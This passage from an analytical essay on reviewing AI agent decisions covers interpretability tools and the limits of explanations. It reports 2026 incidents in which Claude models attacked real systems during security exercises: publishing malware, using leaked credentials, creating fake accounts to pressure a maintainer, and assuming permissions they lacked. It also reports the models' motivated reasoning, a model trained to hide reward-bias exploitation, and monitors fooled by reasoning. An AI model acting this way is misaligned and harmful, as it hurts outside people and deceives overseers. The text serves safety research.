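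Larger models may also be harder to review even if every neuron is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one, but about twenty times as many in total. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether these results hold for the leading companies' private models.

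### Changing the state to test causation

The most direct test of influence is to change the model's state and see whether it acts differently. Researchers can weaken a representation, strengthen it, or replace it with one from another prompt. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) compare these interventions to surgery.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference, Δ, to the model's state, with a number α setting the strength:

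new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With a strong enough edit, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description to say that even numbers would bring a penalty. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random edit. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the model had registered the reward and that the reward influenced its answer.

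For the database agent, reviewers could weaken or strengthen the representation of overnight growth and rerun the decision. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 88 of 100 reruns without any change, in 89 with the representation weakened and in 30 with it strengthened. Then the growth probably had little effect on the original decision, but the agent was capable of responding to it. Reviewers should also test random changes of the same size, because any large enough change may disrupt the agent and stop the deletion.

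A failed edit is harder to interpret because the model may have stored the same fact in several places, or the reviewers may have edited the wrong layer. An artificial change can also have less effect than a natural one, as with the sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted into models' reasoning.

### Knowledge the model does not state

Researchers can study a model's unstated knowledge most reliably when they put that knowledge there themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score models' answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide this. When the model added chocolate to a recipe, a tool for describing its internal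 state produced descriptions that referred to known biases in the scoring systems, even though the researchers had not trained the tool on the documents about the study.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. But if an agent could not have recalled a fact when it needed it, a trace of that fact in the weights doesn't make the error avoidable.

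*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of finding out what a model knows when people can't check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in a report of that name. They imagine an AI guarding a diamond that its owners can see only through a camera in the vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal state may represent the theft, but the owners still see a diamond on camera.

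The owners could train a "reporter" to answer questions from the AI's internal state, using cases where they know the right answer. The reporter might learn to translate what the AI represents, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods give perfect answers in training, because the owners are right about all those cases. Their answers differ only when the owners are wrong, which is when the owners need the reporter most. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to rule out a reporter that predicts human beliefs and found a possible failure in each.

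A probe for the database agent could have the same fault. If engineers labelled the practice tasks by reading the logs, the probe might detect whether an engineer *would think* the database was live. That bears on what the agent should have concluded. Anyone who used the probe to show what the agent had actually registered would be mistaking constructive knowledge for actual knowledge.

Developers can reduce this risk by including tasks where the log would mislead an engineer but the developers know the truth because they built the database. They also need tasks where the log misleads the model, or the probe may track the truth instead of what the model believes. This works well enough for databases because people can eventually find out which ones are live. It will be much harder when a model relies on evidence that people can't follow.

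Natural language autoencoders don't need people to label the answers, but the verbalizer is a capable language model, so its output might describe what the text would suggest to a reader rather than what the model had registered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this happens less than when a model answers a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives the state at only one token, not the whole context.

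### Explanations as evidence in a dispute

Most of these tools come from laboratories where everyone wants the right answer, but an incident review often sets a developer against an injured party. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations produced after a decision are a poor basis for settling such disputes. Different methods give different explanations, there is usually no correct one to compare them with, and the party that provides the explanation can choose the method that suits it.

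The two scores for the agent's warnings, 0 and 0.5, show how easily this could happen. Tools that read the internal state offer a wider choice. For example, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes a family of lenses. In the Haiku experiment, AI agents investigating the model could find the cause of its behaviour with natural language autoencoders, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them. Even with natural language autoencoders, the output mentioned the scoring biases as a general concept only when the researchers applied the tool just before the middle of the model, and not at a later layer. A developer that looked only at the later layer could truthfully report finding no sign of this knowledge.

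*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) adds a mathematical objection. It concerns methods whose scores add up to the total change in the output (*completeness*) and combine in the same way as the models they explain (*linearity*). Many popular methods, including Shapley values, have both properties. The paper proves that such methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about a model, such as whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output.

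For example, let x be the strength of the evidence that a database is live, from 0 to 1, and suppose that two agents both face evidence of strength 1. The probability that agent A asks before deleting rises steadily from 0 to 50% as x goes from 0 to 1. For agent B, it rises from 0 to 90% at x = 0.6, then falls to 50% at x = 1. Completeness gives the evidence a score of 0.5 for both agents, because the probability is 0 at x = 0 and 50% at x = 1 in both cases. Slightly weaker evidence would have made A less likely to ask and B more likely, but a reviewer can't tell from the score which agent they are dealing with.

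The theorem doesn't apply to every tool. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, for a specific question, running the model many times with different inputs can work better than a complex attribution method. A reviewer who wants to know whether a clearer warning would have stopped the deletion can rerun the model many times with a clearer warning and count the deletions.

Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and a comparison against other explanations that could fit the same data. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda makes a related case for judging interpretability by tasks whose results people can test. This approach answers much of the criticism for questions where the truth is eventually known, but it helps less with what a model believed at one moment, because nobody can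 check that directly.

Agreement between methods also helps. Anthropic treats a concept as meaningfully supported when both the natural language autoencoder and the template lens point to it. But two tools that read the same state can make the same mistake, so an experiment that changes the agent's behaviour is more independent evidence than a second reading. Anthropic trusts both tools less than it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

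A practical way to prevent self-serving choices is to let someone other than the developer choose the methods, layers and tokens before anyone has seen the results. The choice then can't favour either side, although it may still be a bad one.

Developers could also make these tools less useful by training against them. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions would teach them to satisfy the reader. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect. A reviewer should ask whether the developer used any interpretability tool to set rewards in training and, if so, give that tool's readings much less weight.

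### What an outside reviewer needs

An outside reviewer needs the model's weights, or supervised access to them, because every tool that reads or edits the model's internal state requires the weights. The reviewer also needs the full recorded context, including the raw reasoning. A company that only rents the model can therefore usually do little more than study the log and run tests through the provider's public service.

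Some tools also take time to build, such as natural language autoencoders, which have to be trained separately for each model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions for several open models, but an outsider investigating a private model depends on its developer. Developers could prepare these tools before release and keep them with the weights, so nobody has to build them under pressure after an incident.

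The reviewer needs to know how often the chosen method is wrong on cases like the disputed one. The best way to find out is a blind test that mixes the disputed case with others whose answers are known. The known cases should come from the same model and include some in which the warning was in the context but the model demonstrably failed to use it.

A method must be tested on many known cases before it can support a serious finding. Suppose it detects 90% of the cases in which a model registered a warning and gives no false positives in 100 tests. Its true false-positive rate could still be about 3%. If the model registers such a warning in only 2% of similar cases, the chance that a positive reading is correct could be as low as 38%. With no false positives in 1,000 tests, the false-positive rate is probably below 0.3%, and that chance rises to at least 86%.

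## What did the reviews of the 2026 Claude incidents find?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems and people during security exercises, while describing these targets as simulated or as part of the exercise. Investigators then used nearly every method covered so far to examine whether the models could have known the targets were real. They found that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the two worst cases, had plenty of evidence that its targets were real and kept explaining it away, though it is still unclear what the model believed.

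### The incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise where the player breaks into a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each model's prompt said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all security companies' scanners, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter that company's database. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its practice target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and deleted a user's account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit an exercise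 it could no longer complete, found that the quit command did not work, and broke into an outsider's machine.

In AISI's incident in late July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The attack failed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model wrote to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the models had no instruction to avoid it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

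### Why Anthropic withdrew its first reading

On 30 July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise described Mythos 5 as "believing it was part of a simulation".

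The evidence for this belief was the models' own reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have drawn such firm conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and had not yet done the experiments that later cast doubt on those statements. AISI was more careful in August, saying it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

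Anthropic's first reading resembled the Nuremberg tribunal's treatment of Rendulic, in which the judges largely accepted his account of what he had believed. One of Anthropic's automated monitors made a similar mistake on the PyPI transcript, where Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the actions as if nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the transcript included that reasoning and about 50% when it didn't.

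The September interpretation is also worse for Anthropic than the July one, so the company had little to gain from revising its view. A configuration error is much easier to fix than a model's tendency to explain away warnings.

### One piece of evidence at a time

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each tool output from the PyPI incident on its own and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% of the outputs real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. Three cases are 1% of roughly 270, so the count probably did not cover all of the run's nearly 1,900 actions.

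In one of the three cases, Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI was blocking automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security scanners later installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

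The internal research model made more effort to find out whether the internet was real. It spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about the question, running tests as it went, and concluded that it was inside a full replica. Separate instances judged 66% of the evidence from this period real, while the model itself had classed 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. The evidence was mixed; for example, security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. When Anthropic reran the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

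This comes close to a test of constructive knowledge, because the separate instances had the same weights and read the same outputs. But the question made them consider a possibility that the original model could ignore. They also lacked the rest of the context, which gave good reason to expect a simulation because the instructions had said there was no internet access.

Being asked directly probably does not explain most of the gap. Anthropic also paused the original run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. From about the 250th action until late in the run, it mostly answered no. Something in the context led it to dismiss evidence it could recognise elsewhere.

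Some of that dismissal may have been justified, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose the instructions made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet. Suppose also that each realistic output is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. If the outputs are independent, then after n of them

odds that it is real = 2ⁿ / 99

The probability that the internet is real is 56% after seven such outputs and 91% after ten, and Mythos 5 saw far more than ten. Its best defence is that the outputs were not independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them. But somebody would have had to build that replica for a single exercise, so a replica should have seemed less plausible as more details turned out to be right.

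### What Mythos 5 answered when asked

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. The figure fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, around the 1,400th action. A reviewer who considered only the moment of publication would therefore see a model that seemed to have no idea it could do harm, and would miss that it had acknowledged the danger more than a thousand actions earlier and carried on. *Barnes v. Felix* favours considering the whole run.

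These answers measure belief imperfectly. The share acknowledging real effects jumped from near zero to about 40% after software compacted the context for the second time, so the wording of a summary may have mattered as well as the evidence. Anthropic also found that the share rose from 13% to 27% when the question came as a note that the operators would not read.

When Mythos 5 admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

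Even at the lower figure, the model's decision may not be excusable. In the earlier database example, the potential losses made it wrong to go ahead without a reliable check if the chance that the target was real was above about 0.1%. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. If the losses here were comparable, a reviewer could find an avoidable error without deciding whether the model was sincere.

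### Evidence that changed its words

Anthropic also resampled Mythos 5 from two points in the transcript after editing what it had just read. At the later point, when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, clearer signs of a real system led it to write that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. At the earlier point, before it had done anything harmful, the edits also did not significantly change its actions.

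If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it thought the target was simulated, more doubt about that should have made it more cautious. But writing that a target "might be real" can express anything from slight doubt that it is simulated to near certainty that it is real, so the experiment does not prove that the model's beliefs were irrelevant.

A further experiment added one line to a tool output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. It could respond to a target being real, but it seems to have needed near certainty before stopping. This resembles a driver who keeps going towards a shape in the road until someone proves it is a pedestrian, which is reckless even if the driver honestly thinks it is probably a shadow.

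A reminder about scope also became less effective as Mythos 5 kept working. The researchers inserted a user message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it had read, 55% after one more turn of its own activity, and 40% after three. It never stopped without the message.

### Weak signals from inside the model

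Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal state in words, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. In its reasoning at 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these actions (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the nearby text suggested this. On a test payment page, for instance, the model wrote that the checkout was simulated, but the description referred to a real one.

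Those 44 cases are suggestive but hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool gives the same signal in an exercise that really is simulated. If that rate is 15%, most of the 44 are not meaningful evidence.

The researchers also applied the tool to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 (4%), the tool's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing a justification, so the tool may just have been describing the text. Anthropic treats the interpretability results as inconclusive on their own.

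### A lucky stop and an assumed permission

The internal research model eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. A reviewer who gave the model full credit for stopping, and so judged it much safer than Mythos 5, would be showing outcome bias in its favour.

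Replacing the company's name with a fictional one lowered the rate to zero. When the researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. It was also more candid than Mythos 5. When asked about its reasoning, it always conceded at least some bias, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and concluded that the environment was real.

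Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, because it could reach the site and the name matched. When questioned during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When asked who had granted the authorisation, it always conceded that it had no permission.

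| Change to what Opus 4.7 saw | Runs in which it still engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A record showing an established business | About 67% |
| A banner forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all only reading |
| An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour, because it already accepted that, but evidence about permission did change what it did. It therefore had something close to actual knowledge that the target was real, and constructive knowledge that it might have no right to attack. When asked to divide the probability among three explanations, it gave an average of 25% to the company being real and unconnected with the exercise. That was high enough that it should have checked, but in reruns of key moments it raised the question of permission only 1.5% of the time.

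### AISI's test of reasonable inference

In October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of its own incident. It examined whether the model's claims about the maintainer were "a reasonable inference based on the information available to the model".

The researchers started from the compaction summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the malicious code. The original summary used the word "personas" for the real people, so the researchers first replaced such words with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, including that an account was much older than the exercise, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would have consequences for real people. They either let the model continue for up to 50 simulated turns or asked it about the maintainer.

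Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in all 25 runs when given all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate with that section could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The edited summary was not a perfectly clear instruction, since it still listed the attack among the next steps. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that people would normally put limits on a task in the prompt, and they counted preparing an attack as continuing it. But the 16 clarifications made it very hard to honestly believe that the maintainer was simulated.

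The answers and the attacks came from separate runs, so a correct answer shows that Mythos 5 could have worked out that the attack would harm someone, but not that it had this in mind when it attacked. The study suggests that training may have taught the model to judge such situations well when asked, without making it apply that judgment during a long task. Reasoning from the attacking runs gives more direct evidence. Across the models tested, 11–57% of these runs included explicit thoughts about harm to real people or systems.

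### Fifteen bad arguments

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds they considered clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of its responses, was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, used to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign of a planted AI persona, but many human programmers use such assistants. If the file is as likely in a real project as in a staged one, it is not evidence either way.

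The model also made worse arguments. In 12% of responses, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year was correct. In 2%, it cited its own posts.

All 15 clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning that depends on which conclusion would let the model finish its task, and not just on the evidence. Lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause, because less capable Anthropic models made such arguments less often.

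The researchers knew that the maintainer was real when they compiled the list of 15 arguments, so hindsight may have made some look worse than they were. One argument is that the other ways into the target seemed blocked. The researchers call this circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. But if an exercise has a solution and every other route is closed, the remaining route becomes somewhat more likely to be the intended one. The arguments about the file and the date fail whether or not the maintainer was real.

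The model's reasoning also got worse as the attacks went on. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 attacks with all the clarifications in place. In later turns, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and gave more invalid arguments. The new evidence did not justify this change. Another model, Opus 5, judged that in 18 runs the tool results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, in six they were neutral, and in one they supported a link. The pattern matches the momentum effect that Anthropic found in the PyPI case.

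### Other models in the same position

Anthropic gave nine models, including Mythos 5 itself, the PyPI transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine. Opus 4.8, an earlier model, did so about 80% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 every time. Most of the remaining four were between 53% and 67%. The other models did better with the same information, which suggests that Mythos 5's mistake wasn't due only to the exercise. The comparison is less clear in the research model's case, where Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time and Opus 4.7 almost never did.

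Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 invented exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
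| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect record here, but mainly because it expected or met obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of 200 runs, so its figure may be too low.

Models other than Mythos 5 also show a gap between what they say and what they do. In replays of AISI's own incident, six of seven models often attacked in conditions where, in separate runs, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

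Anthropic published a parallel report on AISI's incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, and called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested.

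### Do the newer models behave better, or suspect a test?

Anthropic has some direct evidence that training affects biased reasoning. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with certain tasks designed to teach a model to respect limits and one without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. It later took a partly trained copy of the model and trained it on a larger set of such tasks. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

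The same investigation found no single cause of the bias but suggested a plausible one. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. Mythos 5 used this assumption to justify reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025% of its training episodes. The assumption may have been a reasonable starting point, but it did not justify ignoring later evidence.

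However, newer models are also much better at recognising tests. In AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that do not look like tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that investigators found awareness of being tested influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

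Simulated tests have the opposite problem too, because a model that calls its targets simulated is right in a replay, although the models in the incidents were wrong. In Anthropic's new version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in every one of those runs it called either the whole environment or the people in it fake. Some of those attacks may have come from correctly recognising a simulation, so the 82% does not measure how often it would attack real people. This is less of a concern in AISI's replay, where Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated in only 9% of runs.

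Both teams also relied on models to grade the results. AISI used Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify every output. Anthropic could not check all of its graders' decisions by hand and has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in single rates. The rise from 11% to 88% is such a comparison. The contrast between 79% and 1% is less reliable because it compares answers to a direct question with a grader's reading of free-form reasoning. A grader would have to be very wrong to produce a gap that large, but the exact figures are less certain.

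### Which questions the reviews answered

No single method answered all of a review's questions.

| Method | Question it addresses | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the recorded inputs | What reached the model? | Extensive evidence of real systems and people |
| Reading its reasoning | How did it interpret this? | It usually wrote that they were simulated |
| Follow-up questions | How did it interpret this? | Inconsistent answers |
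| Interpretability tools | How did it interpret this? | Weak signs of unstated doubt |
| Reruns with edited evidence | How did its interpretation affect its actions? | Doubt did not stop it, but near certainty usually did |
| Showing evidence piece by piece | Was the interpretation reasonable? | Probably not, since it could recognise most of the signs |
| Checking its arguments | Was the interpretation reasonable? | No, many were invalid and all of those favoured attacking |
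| Giving other models the same transcript | Was the interpretation reasonable? | Probably not, since the others were all more cautious |

In July, Anthropic was too confident about how Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence, and that question is still the least settled. Mythos 5 may have sincerely reached a biased conclusion, or it may have had doubts that it did not write down. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. But a finding that the model should have known better doesn't depend on what it believed.

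METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is conducting an independent review. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement was to run for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings, so the main evidence still comes from Anthropic, which built the models, and AISI, which ran one of the exercises. Anthropic has released the PyPI transcript, which lets outsiders check its reading of the evidence, but they cannot examine the model's internal state without Anthropic's help.

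## Can accuracy stand in for an explanation?

An AI system's accuracy is a good argument for using it but a weak defence of a particular decision, because a system with an excellent record can still ignore clear evidence in its context. Few AI decisions will ever be investigated as thoroughly as Mythos 5 has been. When someone complains about an ordinary decision, the company behind the system is more likely to point to its record. The company may say that people should trust a system that is right 98 times in 100, even though nobody can explain how it works.

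### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for more than half a century, and researchers are still not sure why. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) makes the same point about paracetamol. People trust it because of the trials and regulators behind it, although researchers only partly understand how it works.

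Relying on explanations has also done harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers tried to protect people at high risk of lung cancer by giving them large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than those who weren't. Doctors had a plausible explanation for each treatment, and only testing showed that neither worked as expected. A hospital that insists on a model its doctors can understand, when an opaque one would find more tumours, may be making a similar mistake.

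Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, supports this view. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone who reads a good clock is justified in believing the time it shows without knowing how clocks work.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. Their example is dose-AI, an imagined opaque algorithm that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this includes checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether a result depends on the model's simplifications, the history of similar systems, and expert judgment, so even on their account a single accuracy percentage is not enough to describe reliability.

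Durán and Jongsma also argue that adding an explanation only moves the problem of trust. If engineers build a second program to explain the first, the doctor may see a convincing heat map but now has to trust the second program. This is a fair objection to untested explanations. Their alternative is less clear, because they say that reliability does not require transparency but later say that it does. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out this inconsistency.

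Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable result tells a doctor what to do. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors who fully accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe can still disagree about when to give antibiotics. One gives them immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

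Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers need to predict a system more than they need to explain it. He compares an opaque AI system to a combat dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it will behave and when it may not. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, and doubts that a written description would enable a stranger to do the same. One of his main examples is Iran Air Flight 655, which the US cruiser Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system and poor teamwork between the crew and the machine, and says that explainable software would not have addressed the problem.

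Wood's handler, however, knows much more about the dog than how often it obeys. A dog that obeys 98 times in 100 is safe only with someone who can tell when it is about to disobey. Wood also accepts that explanations help engineers find out why a system went wrong, which is much of an incident reviewer's job. After the Vincennes disaster, investigators compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's reports. The tapes showed the airliner climbing when crew members had said it was descending. An accuracy figure for the combat system could not have revealed this discrepancy.

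### Two models with the same record

Suppose two companies each use a model to label their databases as live or test copies. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad and no further checks are possible, so a model should always choose the more likely label. Each model has labelled 10,000 databases and got 200 wrong.

For 1,000 of Model A's databases, the evidence in the files supports one label with a probability of only 80%. Model A always chooses the likelier label, so it gets about 200 of these wrong, and it makes no other mistakes. Nobody reading the same files could expect to do better. Model B has only 500 ambiguous databases, which account for 100 of its errors. Its other 100 errors are in clear cases. For example, it labelled one database a test copy although its context showed customers placing orders every minute.

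| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ambiguous cases | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 500 |
| Errors in clear cases | 0 of 9,000 | 100 of 9,500 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Avoidable errors | 0 | 100 |

If the companies swapped models, A would make about 100 errors in B's old job, and B would make about 295 in A's. The two records match only because B had easier work.

Suppose that each model mislabels a database and the owner complains. A's mistake is excusable, but B's 98% accuracy doesn't help us decide whether its mistake is too. Even someone who knew that half of B's errors were avoidable would have only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether this one was.

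Accuracy can't show whether B's error was avoidable. A reviewer can settle that by reading what was in B's context and asking what a careful reader would have concluded. This doesn't require an explanation of how B's inner workings produced the label.

### Which cases belong in the record?

A success rate describes a group of cases, and a single decision belongs to many groups. The live database orders_copy, which an agent deleted as a test copy, belongs to the group of all databases, the group with misleading names, and the group with misleading names that also grew overnight. Suppose the agent had previously classified 10,000 databases with 200 errors, 160 of them among the 400 databases with misleading names. Its accuracy was 98% overall, 99.6% for ordinary names and 60% for misleading ones. The developer and the database's owner will quote different figures for the same deletion, 98%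 and 60% respectively.

Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Reliabilism has its own version, because people can describe the process behind a belief broadly or narrowly. A common answer is to use the narrowest group with enough cases to give a stable rate, and the 400 misleading names would qualify. The group should be chosen before anyone knows whom each option favours.

Very similar cases can have very different error rates. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions came in families of four, which varied the details but kept the task and its difficulty the same. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models answered that version wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts (72%), compared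 with 11 of 324 (3%) for the other three versions combined. The researchers had checked that all four were unambiguous and followed the same logic.

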